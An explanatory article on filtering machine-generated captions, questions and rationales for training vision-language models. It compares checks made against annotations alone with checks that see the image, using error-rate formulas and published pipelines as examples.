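# Checking synthetic image-text training data against annotations alone

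## How models write training text for images, and how the text is checked

Synthetic image-text data is text that a model writes about images to train another model. It includes captions, questions with their answers, and rationales, which are step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. The models trained on it are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Some of the synthetic text is wrong about its image, so developers filter it before training. In one method, a second model or an ordinary program compares the new text only with the image's annotations, not with the image itself. Annotations are the labels, boxes, captions, reports or reference answers that already accompany the image. The errors this method can catch depend partly on how the text was produced and partly on what the annotations record.

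### Why models write the text

A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, to a language model already trained on text alone. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI team, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. Pretraining on large numbers of image-text pairs connects the two parts. Fine-tuning on questions and instructions follows, and later phases adjust the model to human preferences or reward answers that a program can verify. In pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text paired with an image. If that text mentions a dog that is not in the picture, training makes the model more likely to mention dogs that are not there.

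The training sets are large. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a pretraining budget of about 2.2 trillion tokens (word pieces), some of it text without images. *Mage-VL* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, lists about 350 million captioned images and 54 million instruction samples, each a question or request about an image with the desired answer.

The web has many images, but the text beside them seldom describes them. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes alt text, the short description that web pages attach to images, as often missing, noisy or only loosely related to the picture. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that web captions in the pretraining data of LLaVA, an early vision-language model, average 9.8 words, while captions in the newer PixMo collection average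 169. One of the web captions, "front panel bracket cover for suzuki", names a product and leaves out everything else in the photograph.

People could write better text, but slowly. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that writing such data takes crowd workers a lot of time and that the task is hard to define for them. *MMR-AD* (2026), a dataset for detecting anomalies in images, adds that the reasoning people write tends to be of low quality. Models are much faster. Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned about 100 million images for training image generators in roughly 1,500 H100 chip-hours. That is about 67,000 captions per chip-hour, too many for a person to read as they are produced.

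### Writing from annotations and writing from the image

Liu and colleagues, who built LLaVA, presented their work as the first attempt to have a text-only model write instruction data about images. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions and labelled boxes. Instead of the pictures, GPT-4 received the captions, which described each scene from several angles, and the boxes, each written as an object's name and four coordinates. From these it wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning, all in the tone of someone looking at the picture. The only new human contribution was a few hand-written examples of each type.

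A generator of this kind receives only the annotations. COCO's boxes give an object's name and position but not its colour, so an answer about colour must come from a caption or a guess. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, showed samples from LLaVA's data in which GPT-4 got colours and locations wrong. They gave GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, 110,000 photographs with their boxes and obtained 220,000 samples, half conversations and half descriptions. Words for colour, position, size and similar details appeared more often in the new data, but that count measures how detailed the text is, not whether the details are right.

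Both methods date from 2023. In 2025 and 2026, the model that writes the text is usually given the image. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, reports that the industry has settled on using vision-language models to re-caption web images in dense detail. Models that take images as input are trained on the same kind of text. For *Qwen3-VL*, a captioning model rewrote web captions using both the image and the original text. For *Mage-VL*, a 32-billion-parameter model re-captioned all 350 million images.

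Where annotations exist, developers now tend to give them to the generator as hints along with the image. The generator for *MMR-AD* receives images with red boxes drawn around the defects, and its instructions give the type of each defect. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) supplies the image, captions and boxes, but forbids the generator from mentioning the captions or boxes because the model being trained will have only the image. *From Stages to States* (2026) goes further and supplies the reference answer. The generator must write a rationale that reaches this answer from visible evidence, without revealing that it was given the answer.

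Models still write training text from text alone, but that source text is now often machine-generated too. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that turned about 80 million largely synthetic captions into questions and answers. In *CoTZero* (2026), one model captions the image, then a second, text-only model breaks the caption into entity-relation-entity triples and writes yes-or-no questions from them. Because the second model cannot see the image, it cannot detect a mistake in the caption, and the mistake carries over into the questions.

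### Annotations and errors

Annotations range from a single label for the whole image to a full inventory of the scene. A box locates an object, and a mask marks its exact pixels. An attribute states a property such as colour or material, and a relation connects two objects. Other annotations are already sentences, such as captions, medical reports, text read off the image, or the reference answer to a question.

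A scene graph gathers many of these annotations into one structure. *PROVISION* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses graphs in which each object is a node with a label, a box, a mask, a depth and a list of attributes, and each relation is an arrow from one node to another. Human-written programs fill templates from the graph, for example by counting the red objects. They produced more than 10 million samples without a language model composing the answers. As long as the graph is accurate, the samples contain no hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. Detection models build graphs for images that have no human-made ones, and the attribute detector had a precision of 90%, meaning that about one in ten of the attributes it reported was wrong.

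Checks still treat annotations as ground truth, even when the annotations are wrong. The table sorts errors in generated text into five kinds, with examples based on an invented photograph of two bicycles, one red and one black, to the left of a bench.

| Kind of error | Example | Annotation that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "A helmet hangs from the red bicycle." | A complete list of objects |
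| Wrong attribute | "One of the bicycles is green." | Attributes, or a caption that gives the colours |
| Wrong count | "Three bicycles stand outside." | One box for every bicycle |
| Wrong relation | "The bicycles are to the right of the bench." | Relations, or box coordinates |
| Wrong inference | "There are two bicycles, so this is a bicycle shop." | A reference answer, if the question has one |

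The last column assumes that the annotation exists. If the annotators never labelled helmets, the absence of a helmet from their list doesn't show that the image has none. Coverage is the share of claims in a generated text that the annotations can confirm or contradict, and it can be low for long captions.

Several of these errors remain common in recent generators. Chandrasegaran and colleagues scored candidate captioning models from 0 to 2 on criteria including spatial relations and attribute binding (attaching a property to the right object). The model they chose scored highest on both, but averaged only 1.60 for spatial relations and 1.55 for attribute binding. Wrong inferences are harder to spot because every fact they rest on may be true. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports that a strong reasoning model, asked to expand short rationales, sometimes produced plausible reasoning that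 led away from the known answer.

### Generator and verifier

Usually, a model called the generator writes a sample of synthetic text, and a verifier then keeps the sample in the training set or removes it. The verifier may be another model, a copy of the generator or a simple program. In an annotation-only check, it receives the sample and the annotations, without the image, and checks whether they disagree. In an image-based check, it receives the sample and the image, with or without the annotations.

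*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues, 2022) introduces VQ2A, a method that turns captions into training data for visual question answering and includes an early form of the annotation-only check. A parser first picks possible answers, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, out of a caption (the paper's example is "two bears are laying down on the ice") and adds "yes" and "no". A language model writes a question to fit each answer. A second language model, trained to answer questions about a text, then answers the question using the caption. VQ2A discards the question-answer pair if the two answers have an F1 score below 0.54, a threshold set by hand. The F1 score combines the share of words in each answer that also occur in the other.

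| Generated question | Intended answer | Verifier's answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many bears are laying on the ice? | two | two | 1.0 | kept |
| What are the bears doing? | laying down | laying down on the ice | 0.7 | kept |
| What are the bears doing? | laying | laying down on the ice | 0.4 | discarded |
| Are the bears sleeping? | no | yes | 0.0 | discarded |

One of the two discarded pairs has a fair answer, "laying", which the filter drops only because it is short. In the other, the caption does not make clear whether the bears are asleep, so the verifier's "yes" and the generator's "no" are both guesses. Questions with the answer "zero" skipped the check. The method borrowed these "how many" questions from other captions, and a manual review of 200 found about 4.5% wrong.

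Changpinyo and colleagues then checked samples of the remaining question-answer pairs against the images. They found that 87.3% of the pairs made from COCO's careful captions were valid, compared with 66.0% of those made from alt text in CC3M, a collection of web images. The procedure was the same for both, and the verifier had approved nearly all of these pairs. Part of the gap must come from captions that did not match their images, a mismatch that a verifier reading only the caption cannot detect.

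Newer pipelines check the text in different ways. In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, a small text model reads the question, the known answer and the rationale, and judges whether the rationale supports the answer. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) uses self-verification, in which a model judges its own output or that of another copy of itself. Here, the model that wrote the questions also marks them right or wrong. Other checkers look at the image. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) has a second vision-language model score each generated paragraph from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the image, and regenerates paragraphs that score below 5 up to three times. The checker in *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) answers each question from the image without seeing the reference answer, and the pipeline keeps a question-answer pair only if the two answers match exactly.

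Some checking happens before the main captioning run. *Mage-VL* used GPT-5 to score trial captions, beginning with a batch of 1,000 images, and revised the captioning prompt over ten rounds, with a human reviewer approving the changes. The captioner then wrote the full corpus with the final prompt. This improves the average caption but does not identify the bad ones. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that research in the field focuses much more on how to generate data than on the quality of the result.

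### How many errors remain

Let p be the share of generated samples that are wrong before the check. The false accept rate, a, is the share of wrong samples that the verifier keeps. The false reject rate, r, is the share of correct samples that it discards. Wrong samples that survive then make up pa of the original total, and correct samples that survive make up (1 − p)(1 − r). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the share of errors in the filtered data:

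**errors left = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r))**

Suppose a generator gets one sample in five wrong (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong samples (a = 0.3) and rejects 10% of correct ones (r = 0.1). Out of 1,000 samples, 200 are wrong, and the verifier keeps 60 of them. It also keeps 720 of the 800 correct samples. The filtered set holds 780 samples, of which 60, or 7.7%, are wrong.

The formula also shows that filtering helps only if a is smaller than 1 − r, that is, if a wrong sample is less likely to survive than a correct one. A verifier that keeps nine samples in ten at random has a = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so it leaves the error share unchanged at 20%. Rejecting more samples is not enough to improve the data. If r in the earlier example rises to 0.5 while a stays at 0.3, the error share of the filtered data rises to 13%, because the verifier rejects more of the correct samples.

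Developers rarely publish all three numbers, but *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* comes close. A strong model scored about 3 million of the developers' machine-written captions, and 15–20% fell below the acceptable level, which gives an estimate of p. (A caption can also score low because it lacks detail, so this p doesn't count only false statements.) The developers then trained smaller judge models, which see the image, and used them to cut 300 million captions to 250 million. Since the judges were more than 90% accurate, the developers estimate that over 99% of the remaining captions are of high quality. But by the formula, if a and r were both 10%, between 1.9% and 2.7% of the remaining captions would still be bad. To get below 1% at the same r, the judges would have to let through no more than about 4–5% of the bad captions, and accuracy above 90% does not guarantee that.

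A single value of a also averages over errors that a verifier catches at very different rates. Of the 60 wrong samples that survive in the invented case, 40 might repeat mistakes in the annotations and 20 might contain errors introduced by the generator. A better text-only verifier could remove most of the 20, but it would still accept the 40 because they agree with the annotations, which are all it can check them against.

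## The case for checking against annotations alone

An annotation-only check compares the synthetic text with the image's annotations instead of asking a model about the image itself. Developers who use it expect a language model to make fewer mistakes comparing the two texts than a vision-language model makes looking at the image. The errors it catches also depend on its design, especially on how it treats statements that the annotations neither confirm nor contradict.

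### From a sentence to verdicts

The verifier receives the generated text, the annotations, and instructions for comparing them. Either the verifier or a model that runs before it divides the text into claims, which are statements that can be true or false on their own. The verifier then marks each claim as supported if the annotations confirm it, contradicted if they rule it out, or not covered if they do neither.

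Suppose the annotations list one person, two cups and a kettle on the stove, and the generator writes, "A woman reaches past three red cups for the kettle on the stove." The sentence contains seven claims.

| Claim | What the annotations record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | One person | Supported |
| The person is a woman | Nothing about sex or gender | Not covered |
| There are three cups | Two cups | Contradicted |
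| The cups are red | No colours | Not covered |
| The kettle is on the stove | Kettle on the stove | Supported |
| The person is reaching for the kettle | No actions | Not covered |
| The cups are between the person and the kettle | No position for the cups | Not covered |

The label "person" is compatible with "woman" but does not confirm it, so marking this claim as supported is a guess. The verdict on the number of cups is reliable only if the annotators marked every cup, which they may not have done. The annotations cover three of the seven claims, or 43%.

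The result depends on how finely the verifier divides the text. If it treats "three red cups" as a single claim, it marks the whole claim as contradicted because the number is wrong, and the result doesn't show that the colour went unchecked. A finer division would add "there are cups" and "there is a stove", both supported, which would raise coverage of the same sentence to five claims out of nine, or 56%. Coverage figures from two pipelines are comparable only if both divide text in the same way.

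Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, turn these three verdicts into a score. Their dataset pairs 1.24 million photographs of disasters with captions, questions and answers, and the score measures how well trained models describe such photographs. A language model labels each claim in a response as matched, contradicted or not in the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match the reference. Recall is the share of facts in the reference that the matched claims cover. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

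**score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

In the kitchen example, precision is 2/7. Recall is 2/3, because the sentence gets the person and the kettle right but not the number of cups. The score is 0.40. Diba and colleagues use the score to evaluate models, but a filter could also compute it and require a minimum.

### Claims that the annotations do not cover

Most filters reject a sample if the annotations contradict any of its claims, but they differ on claims the annotations don't cover. A lenient rule lets these claims through, while a strict rule treats them as failures. The next table applies both rules, and the score, to three versions of the kitchen text.

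| Text | Supported / contradicted / not covered | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman reaches past three red cups for the kettle on the stove." | 2 / 1 / 4 | Rejected | Rejected | 0.40 |
| The same sentence with "two" instead of "three" | 3 / 0 / 4 | Kept | Rejected | 0.60 |
| "One person, two cups and a kettle on the stove." | 3 / 0 / 0 | Kept | Kept | 1.00 |

The strict rule keeps only text that restates the annotations, which a developer could produce from templates without a generator. The lenient rule keeps the corrected sentence along with four unchecked claims, and those claims contain the details that justified running a generator on the image. The score has the same bias as the strict rule, since text with the least detail gets full marks. Diba and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises correct visual details missing from the reference, and they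 describe it as a measure of agreement with the reference, not of visual correctness alone.

The strict rule works better when there is no image. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, a library that generates and filters training data for language models. When one of its generators writes a question and answer from a passage, the library stores that passage with the sample. A judge model later compares the answer with the passage, lists the supported and unsupported claims, and gives a grounding score between 0 and 1. By default, the library rejects samples that score below 0.7. If the score were the share of supported claims, the corrected kitchen sentence would get 0.43 and fail.

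The answer to a question about a handbook page should come from that page, and a claim the page does not support is a fault even if it happens to be true. Image annotations, however, record only part of what an image shows. A claim about the colour of the cups may be true and useful even if no annotator recorded the colour. Rejecting every unsupported claim suits CuratorKIT, but for images it would discard much good text.

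Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *MOZAIC*, avoid a single rule for all claims. They made a dataset of real and faked video clips of people talking and needed a written explanation of what is fake in each clip. They produced the fakes themselves, so they knew whether the face, the whole frame or the voice was artificial. Gemini 3.6 Flash receives eight frames, the audio, and these facts written as numbered claims, then writes an explanation in which every sentence cites the claims it uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then receives the claims and the sentences, but not the clip, and decides whether each sentence follows from the claims.

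Under the verifier's instructions, the writer "may describe what is on screen neutrally", so a sentence about a man at a desk passes even though no claim mentions a desk. But a sentence fails if it mentions "any defect, flaw or oddity that no listed claim gives", or if it calls anything natural or convincing. The check is strict about signs of fakery, because the explanations are meant to teach those, and lenient about the setting. For the kitchen, the same approach might require an annotation for every number but accept colours unchecked. Developers have to decide which errors would do the most harm in training, and the annotations need to be complete for at least those.

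### After a failed check

A pipeline can discard a failed sample, rewrite it or generate a new one. Discarding is simplest, but it throws away the correct claims along with the wrong one. A text model can rewrite the kitchen sentence just by changing "three" to "two". This takes little work, but it leaves "red" as uncertain as before, and it makes the text worse if the annotators missed a cup.

Retrying a failed draft lets the generator process the image again. MOZAIC sends the draft back with a list of problems and the instruction "write it again". CuratorKIT also tries to find the cause of the failure. If a sample's grounding score is between 0.5 and the threshold, the library first asks for new answers at lower temperatures, which make the model's output less random. If the score is below 0.5, it first uses a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage more closely. It makes at most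 five model calls per rejected sample and records the reason if none succeeds.

With the same verifier, retrying failed samples can leave more errors in the data than discarding them, because retrying keeps all the hard images. In the invented case from the previous section, one sample in five is wrong, and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong samples and rejects 10% of correct ones. Suppose the errors are concentrated, so that 500 easy images always yield correct text and the other 500 yield wrong text 40% of the time. If the pipeline discards failures, 780 samples remain and 7.7% of them are wrong, as before. If it retries until every image has a sample that passes, and each attempt is independent of the last, 18% of the hard images' samples are wrong. That is about 91 errors, or 9.1% of the full 1,000 samples. A developer may still prefer retrying, since the hard images are often the ones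 a model needs to learn from.

### Reference answers

Many pipelines check only whether the text reaches the right answer. In *LLaVA-CoT*, an early example, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024) wanted rationales for about 99,000 image questions from existing datasets. They gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the dataset's answer, and told it to write a summary of its approach, a caption, the reasoning and a conclusion that "must match the correct answer exactly". After a format check, the verification prompt contained only the extracted conclusion and the standard answer, and asked whether the response "aligns with the standard answer in meaning" and is not a refusal.

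The prompt for the check does not include the image, the question or the rationale, so a caption that gets every colour wrong passes if the conclusion is right. Because GPT-4o already had the answer, a match is weak evidence that it understood the image. The check mainly removes refusals and responses that did not follow the instructions.

The rationale check in *Long Grounded Thoughts* covers only the last 30 words of the reasoning. The verifier must first "derive the answer solely from the reflection", meaning the rationale, then compare the result with the reference answer and reply yes or no. This order makes sense because a verifier that starts from the answer can easily mistake a vague passage for support.

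Thirty words usually cover just the conclusion, though. The paper includes a rationale by a model trained on this data, for a question about a wristband and a dog. The rationale begins with the claim that there is no dog in the image. After the line "Wait, but the user included a dog in their question", it identifies a small dog on a paddleboard and picks the right option. The last 30 words mention only the dog, the paddle, the wristband and the answer. A verifier given only those words would have no evidence that the model had first denied the dog's existence, or that the question's wording had prompted the reversal.

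The prompt also describes the reference answer as "always correct", which is an assumption. A language model wrote the questions and answers from a machine-written caption and the output of an object detector. Another language model then checked each question for factual and logical errors. A mistake in the caption can pass through both stages, and the rationale check would then reject reasoning that correctly describes the image.

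Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VGR*, combine a check against reference answers with one that uses the image. Their generator, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model, writes a rationale and marks the image regions it relies on. For questions with short, fixed answers, a program measures how similar the generated answer is to the reference by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. This measure tolerates spelling differences but works badly for numbers. It scores "1998" and "1999" as 75% alike because only one of the four digits differs. For open-ended questions, a model compares the rationale with the reference answer. Finally, a model checks whether each marked region, cropped from the image, fits its label.

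The pipeline discards incorrect answers but repairs those it classes as inaccurate. It replaces the final answer with the reference and, for open-ended questions, revises the rationale to match. A coherent rationale that ends in the correct answer can still contain a misread detail, and the repair removes the mismatch that might have exposed it.

Only 14% of the first model's samples passed all the checks. Wang, Kang and colleagues then trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on those that passed, and its pass rate was 40%. Producing the finished dataset of about 158,000 samples would take roughly 1.13 million attempts at the lower rate and 395,000 at the higher one. This large gain in efficiency shows that the smaller model learned to write what the checks accept, but not whether its rationales describe the images more accurately in the parts that no check examines.

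### Descriptions of the image

A description covers more than a single answer does, so it can expose more kinds of error, but its value depends on where it came from. *Text-VQA Aug* generates questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs. One model reads the writing, another finds the objects around it, and a third captions each object. The pipeline joins these captions into one description. A program then selects words that appear in both the writing and the description as possible answers, and a language model with 7 billion parameters writes a question for each. The same model later checks each question-answer pair against the description, under instructions to count "any incomplete answer" as wrong.

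The dataset has 72,490 question-answer pairs from 44,581 images. The program takes the answers from the description, so the description is unlikely to contradict them. The check can still find a question that does not fit its answer. But if the first model misreads "Bakery" as "Battery" and the captioning model repeats the word, the description, the question and the answer all agree, and the pair passes.

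DisasterVLG has much richer descriptions but does not rely on them for verification. GPT-5 looks at each photograph and records a caption, the likely type of incident with the visible evidence for it, the spatial relations between objects, and anything uncertain. It then uses these records to write 12 to 15 question-answer pairs, plus up to five yes-or-no questions about absent things. Each pair lists the records it came from and the evidence for the answer. An annotation-only check would be easy to run because a text model could look up the listed records and see whether they support the answer.

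Such a check would only show that GPT-5's answers agree with its own account of the photograph. For their test set of 38,000 images, Diba and colleagues instead gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the photograph along with the records and asked it to correct clear errors. Human reviewers checked a sample of the proposed corrections and found that about 70% of the major ones were valid, but fewer than 20% of the moderate ones, so the developers accepted only major corrections. In a later human review of 1,500 images, 1.3% of caption claims and 2.1% of answers still needed minor changes. The many invalid moderate corrections show that a verifier that sees the image can itself add errors, which is one reason other developers give for hiding the image.

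### Tool output and checked text

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates the annotations during the check. Its pipeline writes new questions for testing vision-language models, not for training them, but the check would work the same way for training data. Several models propose questions about an image, and the pipeline selects the best. Each question comes with an answer and a plan, which is a list of operations that should lead to that answer. For "How many cups are on the counter?", a plan might run an object detector and count the cups it finds.

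Software tools carry out the plan on the image and return text. A language model that the paper calls "vision-blind" receives the question and this text. It does not receive the proposed answer. It produces the most probable answer given the question *q* and the tool results *z*₁ to *z*ₖ:

**â = argmax P(y | q, z₁, …, zₖ)**

The pipeline keeps the question only if this answer equals the proposed one. VQ2A, the 2022 method described earlier, works on the same principle but uses a caption instead of tool results. Hiding the proposed answer prevents the verifier from simply approving a plausible suggestion. Of the answers in the pipeline's finished set of about 5,900 questions, 96.06% were correct on manual review. This figure describes the whole pipeline, including the selection among several proposals, so it does not isolate the effect of the vision-blind check.

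MOZAIC uses text that has passed one check as the standard for the next. After the first review, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrites the approved sentences as a single paragraph, without access to the clip. It then compares the paragraph with the approved sentences and looks for new details or changes in the strength of the evidence. The verifier can apply the strict rule to everything at this stage because the approved sentences already describe the setting, so any detail they lack must have entered during the rewriting. However, the check treats any mistake in an approved sentence as ground truth. The model is also reviewing its own writing, which brings different risks.

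Of the 16,995 explanations in the final dataset, 72.7% passed the first review on the first attempt and 27.3% on the second. After the rewriting, 2.0% needed correction. These figures leave out any drafts that the pipeline abandoned, so the true failure rate may be higher. Three of the authors assessed the explanations for 400 clips and accepted 99.2%. This is impressive, but they were judging their own project and read the text before its final rewording.

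### Why developers withhold the image

The first argument is that language models handle text better than vision-language models handle images. Citing earlier work, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) write in *VAPR* that language models' understanding of text "is typically more reliable than the image-text comprehension" of vision-language models. They use this to justify a way of writing data rather than checking it. Their pipeline produces pairs of right and wrong answers, from which a model learns to prefer the right one. GPT-4o receives a question and its correct answer, without the image, and changes one detail in the answer, such as "four planes" to "six planes". In a human review of 500 such edits, 97% met the criteria.

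The review shows that a text model can reliably write a sentence that contradicts a given one. Spotting a contradiction in a long caption is a related but harder skill, because the verifier does not know whether the caption contains an error or where it would be.

Even perfect reading has a limit. Let c be the share of wrong samples that contain an error the annotations could expose, and let d be the share of those that the verifier notices. Under the lenient rule, the false accept rate is

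**a = 1 − cd**

If the annotations could expose half of the wrong samples (c = 0.5) and the verifier detects 95% of those (d = 0.95), then a is 0.525. A verifier that never misses a contradiction would only lower a to 0.5. An image-based verifier is not limited by c, and would also reach 0.525 if it detected 47.5% of all wrong samples. The argument from reliability is therefore strongest where the annotations cover nearly everything that the generator might get wrong.

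A second argument is that a model checking text against the image may repeat the generator's mistakes. In the kitchen example, the generator might mistake a folded red towel for a third cup. A vision-language model checking the sentence might do the same, particularly if it resembles the generator. The towel's appearance wouldn't affect a check against an annotation list with two cups on it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues give this reason most directly, writing that they "decouple correctness verification from direct vision-based model judgment" to deal with visual hallucinations.

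Hiding the image achieves this only if the annotations come from a source that does not share the generator's mistake. A person who drew boxes around the cups is such a source. The description in *Text-VQA Aug* is not, because the questions and answers come from it. *MMBench-Live* falls in between because its tools examine the image separately from the generator but follow the generator's plan. If the plan directs a tool to the wrong part of the image, the tool may accurately describe the wrong object, and the vision-blind model will confirm the wrong answer.

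The third argument, and the easiest to quantify, is that checking against annotations alone takes less compute. The standard LLaVA-NeXT setup, which Wang, Kang and colleagues use as their baseline, converts one image into as many as 2,880 tokens. The kitchen annotations would take about 20. For a million samples, that is up to 2.9 billion tokens of image input compared with 20 million tokens of annotations, not counting the generated text that both kinds of verifier must read. The verifier can also be small. *Long Grounded Thoughts*, with more than a million problems, uses a model that runs locally to filter "without relying on expensive external judges". For the edits in *VAPR*, replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B produced trained models that reached 99% of the original performance. These savings depend on annotations that already exist. If a pipeline must first run captioning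 models or detectors to create them, as *Text-VQA Aug* does, it still uses much of the compute needed to process the image, only at an earlier stage.

MOZAIC suggests a further reason, which applies when the annotations record something that models can hardly detect. Raza and colleagues asked 12 models that process video and sound to say whether the picture, the voice, both or neither had been faked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It recognised only 7.5% of the clips in which the voice alone was fake. A verifier of similar ability that watched the clips would often have rejected correct explanations because it saw and heard nothing wrong. The records of how each clip was made show what was faked, so the verifier doesn't need to watch it. Medical images with laboratory results, or photographs with a known place and date,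 could offer the same advantage if the generated text keeps to what those records contain.

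## The case for letting the verifier see the image, and for combining checks

The records behind MOZAIC's clips contain facts that a viewer could hardly detect. Most photographs, however, show far more than any annotator wrote down, which is the main reason some developers give the verifier the image. Several of them also add text-only checks or simple programs, which catch errors that a model looking at the image can miss.

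### What only the image can settle

A vision-language model learns to connect a caption with a picture, so the caption has to fit the picture. A caption can match every annotation and still be false. In the kitchen example, a verifier with the photograph could judge the four claims that the annotations did not cover, such as the colour of the cups. It could also detect a third cup that the annotator overlooked.

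Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *VeriSciQA*, which presents a dataset of multiple-choice questions about figures in scientific papers. A filter that cannot see the figure cannot tell whether the figure supports an answer, or whether the figure and its caption contain enough information to reach it. For example, a paper's text may state that a curve belongs to a model with a learning rate of 0.01, while the figure shows only an unlabelled curve. A question about the learning rate then has a correct answer that no one could read off the figure. A check against the paper's text would approve the question, and a model trained on it would learn to guess.

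### An audit of 140 samples

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, hand-checked every sample from one run of an image-based filter, including those it rejected. Their pipeline starts from the name of a visual skill, such as judging depth. GPT-5.2 writes a question, its answer and a detailed prompt, and an image generator draws a picture from the prompt. The pipeline then merges the question and answer into one statement, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere". Gemini 3 Pro receives the picture and the statement, along with instructions to ignore minor details, and replies yes or no. After a "no", the pipeline can edit the picture or try again before it drops the sample.

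Most synthetic training text describes an existing image, and the text may be wrong. When the image is instead generated from a prompt, the text comes first and the image may fail to match it. An annotation-only check would be useless in this case because the only annotation is the prompt, which already contains the answer. The text would agree with the prompt in every sample, whether or not the image did.

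| | Verifier kept | Verifier rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture matches the text | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Picture does not match | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Before the check, 22.1% of the samples were wrong. The verifier accepted 1 of the 31 wrong samples (3.2%) and rejected 10 of the 109 correct ones (9.2%). Putting these values into the formula for the errors left after filtering gives

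**(0.221 × 0.032) / (0.221 × 0.032 + 0.779 × 0.908) ≈ 0.01**

or one bad sample in the 100 that the verifier kept. For an annotation-only check with the lenient rule to reach the same false accept rate, the annotations would have to expose at least 97% of the wrong samples.

The result rests on one accepted error out of 31, so the 95% confidence interval for the false accept rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. At the upper end, about 5% of the kept samples would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe the estimate as indicative because it comes from one run. They illustrate two of the verifier's mistakes, both about direction. It accepted a sailboat whose bow pointed right when the statement said left, and it rejected a forklift correctly described as facing the camera.

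The task is also easier than checking an ordinary caption. The verifier judges one short statement at a time, whereas a long caption may contain dozens of claims. The model that wrote the text also never saw the picture, so it could not have misread it. When a vision-language model describes a photograph, its errors often come from details that are hard to see, which may also mislead the verifier. The 3.2% figure therefore probably applies better to similar pipelines than to image-based checks of captions.

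Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the verifier has to be stronger than the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 1,000 samples about orientation and direction, with pictures from an open image generator. In one version Gemini 3 Pro filtered the samples, and in the other the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B did. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the untrained model.

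| Benchmark | Filtered by Gemini 3 Pro | Filtered by Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench-2D | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| CV-Bench-3D | +7.9 | +6.8 |
| RealWorldQA | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| BLINK | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | +0.9 | +1.0 |

The small verifier did about as well. With 10,000 samples across ten skills, the data it filtered improved the model on all five perception scores, by 0.9 to 9.2 points. The paper calls this self-verification, although the model is judging images that another model generated.

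But this comparison has no version trained on unfiltered samples, so it does not show that the small verifier improved the data. The gains could come mostly from the samples themselves. A separate test included unfiltered data and used Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier, with the pipeline's usual image generator. Again using 1,000 samples on direction, the model trained on filtered data scored higher on five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and the model trained on unfiltered data fell below the untrained model on three of them. Filtering by a strong model seems to have helped there, but it is still unclear whether the 3-billion-parameter verifier removes enough bad samples to matter.

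### Hiding the answer instead of the image

The verifier in VisionFoundry is given the statement before it decides. A statement such as "The sailboat's bow is pointing left" may bias it toward agreeing. The checker in *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* avoids this problem because it answers each question from the image without the reference answer.

The rest of the pipeline supports that design. The generator writes only multiple-choice and numeric-answer questions, so that a program can test answers for an exact match. Rules remove duplicate options and wording that gives the answer away, and the pipeline shuffles the options so that their order doesn't reveal the answer. The checker receives an object's location only if the question refers to a marked region.

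Hiding the image keeps a verifier from misreading it, and hiding the proposed answer keeps the verifier from simply agreeing with it. The checker for Xiaomi-Lens-0 sees the image but not the answer, so it may still count the folded towel in the kitchen as a third cup. If the generator made the same mistake, the two wrong answers match and the pipeline keeps the pair. The vision-blind model in *MMBench-Live* sees neither the image nor the answer.

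The remaining risk depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Suppose the generator gets 20% of four-option questions wrong and the checker answers 80% correctly. If the checker's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks the generator's wrong answer 6.7% of the time, and 2% of the kept pairs are wrong. If the checker instead makes the same mistake on half of the questions the generator got wrong, 13.5% of the kept pairs are wrong. In both cases the pipeline also loses 20% of the correct pairs because the checker gets them wrong. These are likely to be the hardest questions, so losing them may matter to a developer who wants a model to improve on hard questions.

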